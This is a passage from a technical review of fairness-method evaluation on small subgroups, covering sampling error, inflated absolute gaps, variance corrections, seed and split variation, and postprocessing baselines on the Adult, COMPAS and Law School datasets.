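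Removing positive cases is a kind of under-sampling, so the poor result there is relevant to scarce subgroups. But removing cases at random leaves prevalence, presentation and annotation unchanged, so it creates no bias for the encoder to remove. By this argument, hiding race and gender is not an obvious remedy for having few Black women in the data. However, the evidence comes from images, and the study did not include tabular data such as Adult.

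Supporters of fair representations can accept the theorem but reject the goal it assumes. Jovanović and colleagues start from a data producer who cannot control its customers. Such a producer gives up some accuracy to limit what the least scrupulous customer can do. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss. In the Adult experiment, most of the parity gain came with a loss of less than one point of accuracy. And when the test labels are biased too, high accuracy partly means reproducing the bias, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. This defense applies to a company that sells representations to strangers, but hardly to a hospital that runs its own model and trusts its labels.

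Another defense is that hiding the group can make errors more equal. Zhao and Gordon proved that the difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the unpredictability of the labels in both groups, the distance between the groups' representations, and the difference between the best prediction rules for each group. A fair encoder reduces the distance between representations. On Adult, this did little to equalize errors, presumably because the other two terms are large. The difference in error rates between men and women was 11.5 points without an adversary and between 10.6 and 11.6 with one.

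The last reply applies directly to small subgroups. The futility argument depends on an ordinary model having enough data to learn which features to ignore. Jones and colleagues concede that with too little data, a fairness constraint might help by ruling out bad solutions, though they doubt that this matters for large modern models. The digit experiment by Reddy and colleagues gives the idea some support, because color was unrelated to the label. When blue training images were very rare, LAFTR did far better on them than an ordinary fully connected network, but a convolutional network did better still without being trained to hide color.

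## How much of a measured gap is noise

A measured gap depends partly on how a probe treats the subgroups and partly on chance, which affects who is in the test data, who remains after under-sampling, and how training turns out. On Adult, Law School and COMPAS, chance alone can produce gaps of several points, about as large as many reported improvements. The large comparisons of fairness methods described here date from 2018 to 2023 and omit the newest encoders, but the statistics apply to any method.

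### The error in a single rate

Suppose a subgroup has n people with a positive label and the probe correctly classifies a share p of them. The standard error of this true positive rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that unlimited test data would give. With 40 positive cases and a measured rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

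The table applies the formula to the smallest group used to calculate an error rate in each dataset. It assumes the usual test file for Adult and a 30% test set for Law School and COMPAS. For COMPAS, it also assumes that white women are rearrested at the same rate as white defendants overall.

| | Adult | Law School | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | Black women with high incomes | Black men who failed the bar exam at the first attempt | White women with a new arrest |
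| People in the test data | 42 | 63 | 57 |
| Standard error at a rate of 50% | 7.7 points | 6.3 points | 6.6 points |
| People in the whole dataset | 126 | 211 | 188 |
| Standard error if all of them were tested | 4.5 points | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |

Repeated splitting cannot improve on the limit in the last row, because Adult contains only 126 high-earning Black women even if a researcher rotates the test set until everyone has been in it.

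The measured gap between two groups includes the sampling error of both. The Adult test file has about 2,900 high-earning white men, so their true positive rate adds little error, and the standard error of the gap between them and Black women is 7.8 points. A standard significance test would detect a true gap of about 22 points 80% of the time, and smaller gaps less often. Chance affects demographic parity much less than equal opportunity, because the rate of positive predictions for Black women in Adult is calculated from all 695 of them and has a standard error of about 1 point.

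### Why absolute gaps are too large

Fairness scores usually use the absolute value of a difference, which makes them too high on average. If a probe performs equally well on two groups, the measured difference is as likely to be +5 points as −5. Signed differences like these cancel out over many tests, but their absolute values don't. With a standard error of s, the expected absolute gap is s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s. For s = 0.08, a perfectly fair probe would have an average measured gap of about 0.06.

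This inflation shrinks as the true gap grows. With the same standard error, a true gap of 10 points gives an average measured gap of 10.8, and a true gap of 20 points gives 20.0. The measured reduction therefore understates a good method's effect. A method that removed a 10-point gap entirely would appear, on average, to have reduced it from 10.8 points to 6.4.

The mean gap over the six pairs of subgroups is also noisy. If a probe correctly classified exactly half of the high earners in every subgroup of the population, chance alone would still produce a mean gap of about 4.8 points on the Adult test file. The three pairs that include Black women account for two thirds of that gap. If Black women already have the lowest rate and chance lowers it by another 8 points, the mean gap rises by 4 points.

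Under-sampling the test data makes the measured gap noisier. With only 10 high-earning Black women in the test data, the standard error would be 16 points, and even a fair probe would show an average gap of about 13 points between them and white men. A researcher who under-sampled both the training and test data could mistake this noise for an effect of under-sampling on the encoder.

Lum and colleagues used simulations to test six common ways to summarize differences between groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance. They split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries were too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. Adding age to a test of race and gender can therefore make the same model look less fair just because the groups are smaller.

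### Correcting the variance

The variance is the easiest of these summaries to correct. Each measured rate is the true rate plus an independent error, so the variance of the measured rates is, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error. Lum and colleagues subtract the second part:

corrected variance = V − (1/K) × Σ s_k²,

where V is the variance of the measured rates across K subgroups and s_k is the standard error for subgroup k. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have long used it.

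For the probe with true positive rates of 0.70 for white men, 0.60 for white women, 0.60 for Black men and 0.50 for Black women, the variance between subgroups is 0.0067. Subtracting the average squared standard error on the Adult test file, 0.0021, leaves 0.0046. This lowers the standard deviation between subgroups from 8.2 to 6.8 percentage points. The squared standard error for Black women makes up almost three quarters of the correction.

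Researchers often use the bootstrap to attach an interval to such an estimate. They draw a new sample of people from the test data, at random with replacement and of the same size, recompute the score, and repeat this hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But the original data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds the same amount again, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much from each resampled variance as from the original variance.

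In a simulation of 100 groups with identical true rates, the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary 95% intervals never contained zero in 1,000 attempts, even with the single correction, while intervals with the double correction contained it more than 99% of the time. On the Adult data, the ordinary intervals indicated real differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

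Even after the correction, a variance computed from only four subgroup rates is imprecise, and it doesn't show which subgroup the model serves badly. The correction can also fail where the data are scarcest, because the estimated standard error falls to zero when a probe happens to classify everyone in a tiny group correctly.

### What five seeds leave out

Many papers run each method with five random seeds and report the standard deviation. The seed is only one source of variation.

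| Source | What can change | Do five seeds include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights, order of the training rows, added noise | Yes |
| Under-sampling | Which Black women remain in the training data | Only if each run draws them again |
| Train-test split | Who is in the test data | Only if each run splits the data again |
| Tuning | Fairness weight, temperature, size of the probe | Only if each run repeats the tuning |
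| Preparation | Missing values, merged races, version of the label | No |

If the split is fixed, all five runs are tested on the same 42 high-earning Black women. If these women are unusually hard to classify, they raise the error rate by about the same amount in every run. Training 500 models instead of five would give a very precise average for these 42 women, but would not show how the models perform on other women. The spreads reported for InfoCORE, such as 0.8 points for equal opportunity on Adult, therefore understate the uncertainty unless the split changed with the seed.

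Suppose results have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, 2 points across draws of the under-sampled rows and 4 points across splits. If these sources are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(1 + 4 + 16), or about 4.6 points. A paper that varied only the seed would report 1 point. A researcher can measure each source's contribution by training models with several seeds on each draw and making several draws from each split.

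Besides adding variation, tuning can make a method look fairer than it is. Suppose 20 settings are equally fair and chance shifts each one's measured gap independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of the 20 gaps will be almost 4 points too low on average. Researchers should therefore choose settings on validation data and use the test data only once.

Testing two methods on the same people removes some of the noise, because the difficult cases are the same for both. Suppose two probes agree on 36 of the 42 high-earning Black women, and of the other six, the first correctly classifies five and the second correctly classifies the remaining one. Their true positive rates differ by 9.5 points, with a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with about 11 if each probe had been tested on different women. Even so, if the probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven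 would occur 22% of the time.

### How much results vary between splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran several fairness methods on ten random splits of each of five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. The fairness scores varied more than they expected, and they could find no earlier mention of this variation. One method seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness by sex on Adult, but its fairness varied so much between splits that they hesitated to recommend it. Its results varied far more when it handled race and sex together than when it handled either alone.

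*FairPrep* (2019) could not reproduce these results exactly but found a similar level of variability. It also found that Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings, which may have put some of those classifiers at a disadvantage in the comparison.

A later benchmark shows how large the noise is. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary model ten times on each dataset, changing both the split and the seed. The table gives means and standard deviations, in percentages or percentage points.

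| | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| Adult, by race | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 12.2 ± 0.7 | 8.8 ± 2.9 | 13.1 ± 2.7 |
| COMPAS, by gender | 67.1 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 4.7 | 19.7 ± 6.0 |
| COMPAS, by race | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 20.1 ± 4.0 | 29.0 ± 6.7 |

Accuracy barely changes between runs on Adult, but a single run could give an equal opportunity gap between men and women of anywhere from 2 to 14 points. Gaps between the four race and gender subgroups would vary more because they rely on fewer people. Adult has about 1,670 high-earning women, 13 times the number of high-earning Black women.

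*FFB* covers 45,079 runs, none on Law School. Adversarial debiasing, in which the adversary receives only the model's predictions, gave scattered results that its fairness weight hardly controlled. LAFTR, whose adversary receives the representation, had the most stable fairness scores during training. A penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence that *FairSplit* also uses, offered the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *FFB* notes that the accuracies reported for Adult in earlier papers differ by up to 17 points, far more than the variation between its own runs, so data preparation and setup can matter more than the seed.

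### Does chance explain most unfairness?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argue that much of the unfairness reported on these benchmarks comes from relying on a few models. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and repeated this for ten splits. For each person in the test data, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree:

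1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)),

where B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict "no" and "yes", and B is their total. If 91 of the 101 models predict "yes" and 10 predict "no", self-consistency is 0.82. If they divide 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, so two models agree no more often than two coin tosses.

With random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of defendants had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so whether a model flags them is essentially random. A fairness score doesn't show this if the randomness affects both groups equally. Predictions on Adult were more stable overall, but less stable for men than for women.

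Cooper and colleagues then combined many models and made no prediction for people with a self-consistency below 0.75. On COMPAS, this produced the 1.8 to 3 point gap mentioned earlier between the false positive rates of white and non-white defendants. They conclude that almost all the benchmarks are close to fair once they account for arbitrariness, with Adult by sex as one of two exceptions.

This conclusion goes too far, because refusing to predict removes the hardest cases, which for random forests on COMPAS would be almost half of the people. The rates also seem to be shares of everyone in the group. On Adult, the false negative rates given for single models are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, although ordinary models miss around half of the high earners of both sexes. Rates that low make sense only if the denominator includes low earners.

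If the COMPAS rates are also shares of the whole group, they understate the gap, because a smaller proportion of non-white defendants than white defendants have a negative label. The single models' rates of 14.7% for non-white and 12.6% for white defendants would then correspond to ordinary false positive rates of about 29% and 21%, a gap of 8 points instead of 2.

Other evidence also suggests that the gaps on COMPAS are real, although chance makes their size uncertain. In the table above, the equal opportunity gap by race is 20 points, five times its standard deviation. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports an audit of an ordinary model on COMPAS that covered 35 overlapping subgroups defined by race, sex and age. On average, 27 of them had true positive rates significantly different from everyone else's, even after a correction for testing many subgroups.

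### Do elaborate methods beat separate cut-offs?

A fairness method can also look better than it is because of the model it is compared with. The simplest alternative is postprocessing, in which Hardt and colleagues adjust a model's outputs by giving each group its own cut-off. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether more elaborate methods improve on it. They identify two common errors in earlier comparisons: comparing methods that started from models of different quality, and comparing methods that reached different levels of fairness.

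They correct for the first error with a step called unprocessing. Suppose a fair model is 82% accurate with a gap of 3 points, and an ordinary model is 85% accurate with a gap of 15. Neither is better on both measures. The researcher gives the fair model the group cut-offs that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. If it reaches only 83%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. Adjusting the ordinary model's cut-offs to allow a gap of 3 points should then match or beat the fair model's accuracy.

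Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on the five Folktables tasks and a survey of medical spending. The main tests compared four racial groups, and others compared only the two largest. For each dataset, they tried 20 combinations of model and fairness method with 50 settings each, then postprocessed only the model with the most accurate scores. At every level of fairness, the postprocessed model matched or beat all the others. The 2013 encoder by Zemel and colleagues could achieve small gaps, but with much lower accuracy.

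Cruz and Hardt's result is strong evidence that a new method needs postprocessing as a baseline, but it doesn't make encoders pointless. Group cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's race and gender, which a fair representation is supposed to hide. Cruz and Hardt also used large datasets and did not test scarce subgroups or any recent encoder. In Adult, a researcher would have to choose the cut-off for Black women from a few dozen high earners, so noise in their true positive rate would affect the cut-off.

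### Remedies for small subgroups

The easiest improvement is to report each difference with its sign and a bootstrap interval. A signed difference, such as Black women's rate minus white men's rate, is not biased upward, because chance errors in the two directions cancel out on average. To compare two encoders, the researcher resamples people within each subgroup, scores both encoders on the same resampled people, and records the difference between their scores. This captures uncertainty from the test data, but measuring variation from training requires retraining the encoders.

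The bootstrap fails for tiny groups with extreme rates. If a probe correctly classifies all 10 positive cases in a subgroup, every resample also gives 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width. A Wilson interval, which is a standard interval for proportions, would run from 72% to 100%.

Another remedy is partial pooling, which combines a subgroup's own rate with an estimate from the other subgroups. The weight on the subgroup's own rate is

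τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s is its standard error and τ is how far true rates typically lie from the estimate. Suppose Black women's measured rate is 50%, the other subgroups suggest 60%, and τ is 10 points. With 42 high earners, the weight is 0.63 and the pooled rate is 54%. With 10, the weight is 0.29 and the pooled rate is 57%.

Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it pulls the smallest subgroup's estimate most strongly toward the others. If Black women face a problem that neither white women nor Black men share, pooling hides part of it. A paper that uses pooling should also report the unpooled rates. The same idea can be used in training. Kim and colleagues mention a Bayesian method that borrows information from large subgroups to fit models for small ones, but object that it doesn't guarantee fairness by race or gender alone.

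*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduces significance-aware training, which builds uncertainty into the fairness penalty. The paper defines significant excess as the distance between zero and the nearest end of a gap's confidence interval. A gap of 15 points with an interval from 3 to 27 has a significant excess of 3 points. If the interval runs from −1 to 31, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero. The training method, SAFER, mainly penalizes the part of each subgroup's gap that exceeds a similar threshold, so the model loses less accuracy correcting differences that may be due to chance.

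The Adult test used the small training set mentioned earlier, with about 228 overlapping subgroups. Among settings that at least halved the average significant excess in true positive rates, SAFER had an AUC of 0.882, compared with 0.862 for an ordinary penalty on squared gaps. On COMPAS, the AUCs were 0.715 for SAFER and 0.717 for the ordinary penalty, although SAFER's predicted probabilities were somewhat better. Removing SAFER's significance threshold made no difference on COMPAS and mattered on Adult only when the penalty was strong, so part of the gain comes from other features of the method.

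SAFER is least able to detect gaps in small subgroups, which is a serious weakness for experiments that deliberately under-sample them. In simulated data with a true gap of 15 points, the significance test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 positive cases, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. When the test detects no gap, the paper recommends treating the result as inconclusive, not as evidence of fairness, and looking for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which features it uses.

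### What a sound comparison must report

For each dataset, a paper should first give the number of people in every combination of subgroup and label in the test data, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. It should then report the four true positive rates and four false positive rates with intervals, alongside any average gap. The false positive rates need the most attention on Law School because so few people fail. A paper that uses COMPAS should state whether it uses the file with the sampling error. The label and any merged racial groups should be defined for all three datasets.

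The paper should repeat the experiment with different splits, under-sampled subsets and seeds, and report how much each contributes to the variation in the measured gap. Dividing the standard deviation over ten splits by √10 understates the standard error, because the splits reuse the same people. The paper should also compare methods person by person on the same test data, as in the example with 42 women.

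Every method, including the simple ones, needs the same amount of tuning. The baselines should include an ordinary encoder, the same encoder trained with subgroup weights, and an ordinary model with separate cut-offs. The last should be labeled as requiring race and gender at the time of the decision. The paper can attribute a difference to scarcity only if it shows results for several allocations with the same total number of rows and states which allocation it used to train the probe.

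Researchers have mostly evaluated fairness methods on one dataset at a time, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which applies one postprocessing method to eight evaluations, including Law School and COMPAS. Agreement across datasets is useful, but three small test sets can't replace a large one. Measuring Black women's true positive rate on the Adult task with a standard error of 2 points requires about 625 high earners. At Adult's base rate, that means more than 10,000 Black women in the test data. The entire Adult dataset has 2,084 Black women, so that precision requires a larger dataset such as Folktables.
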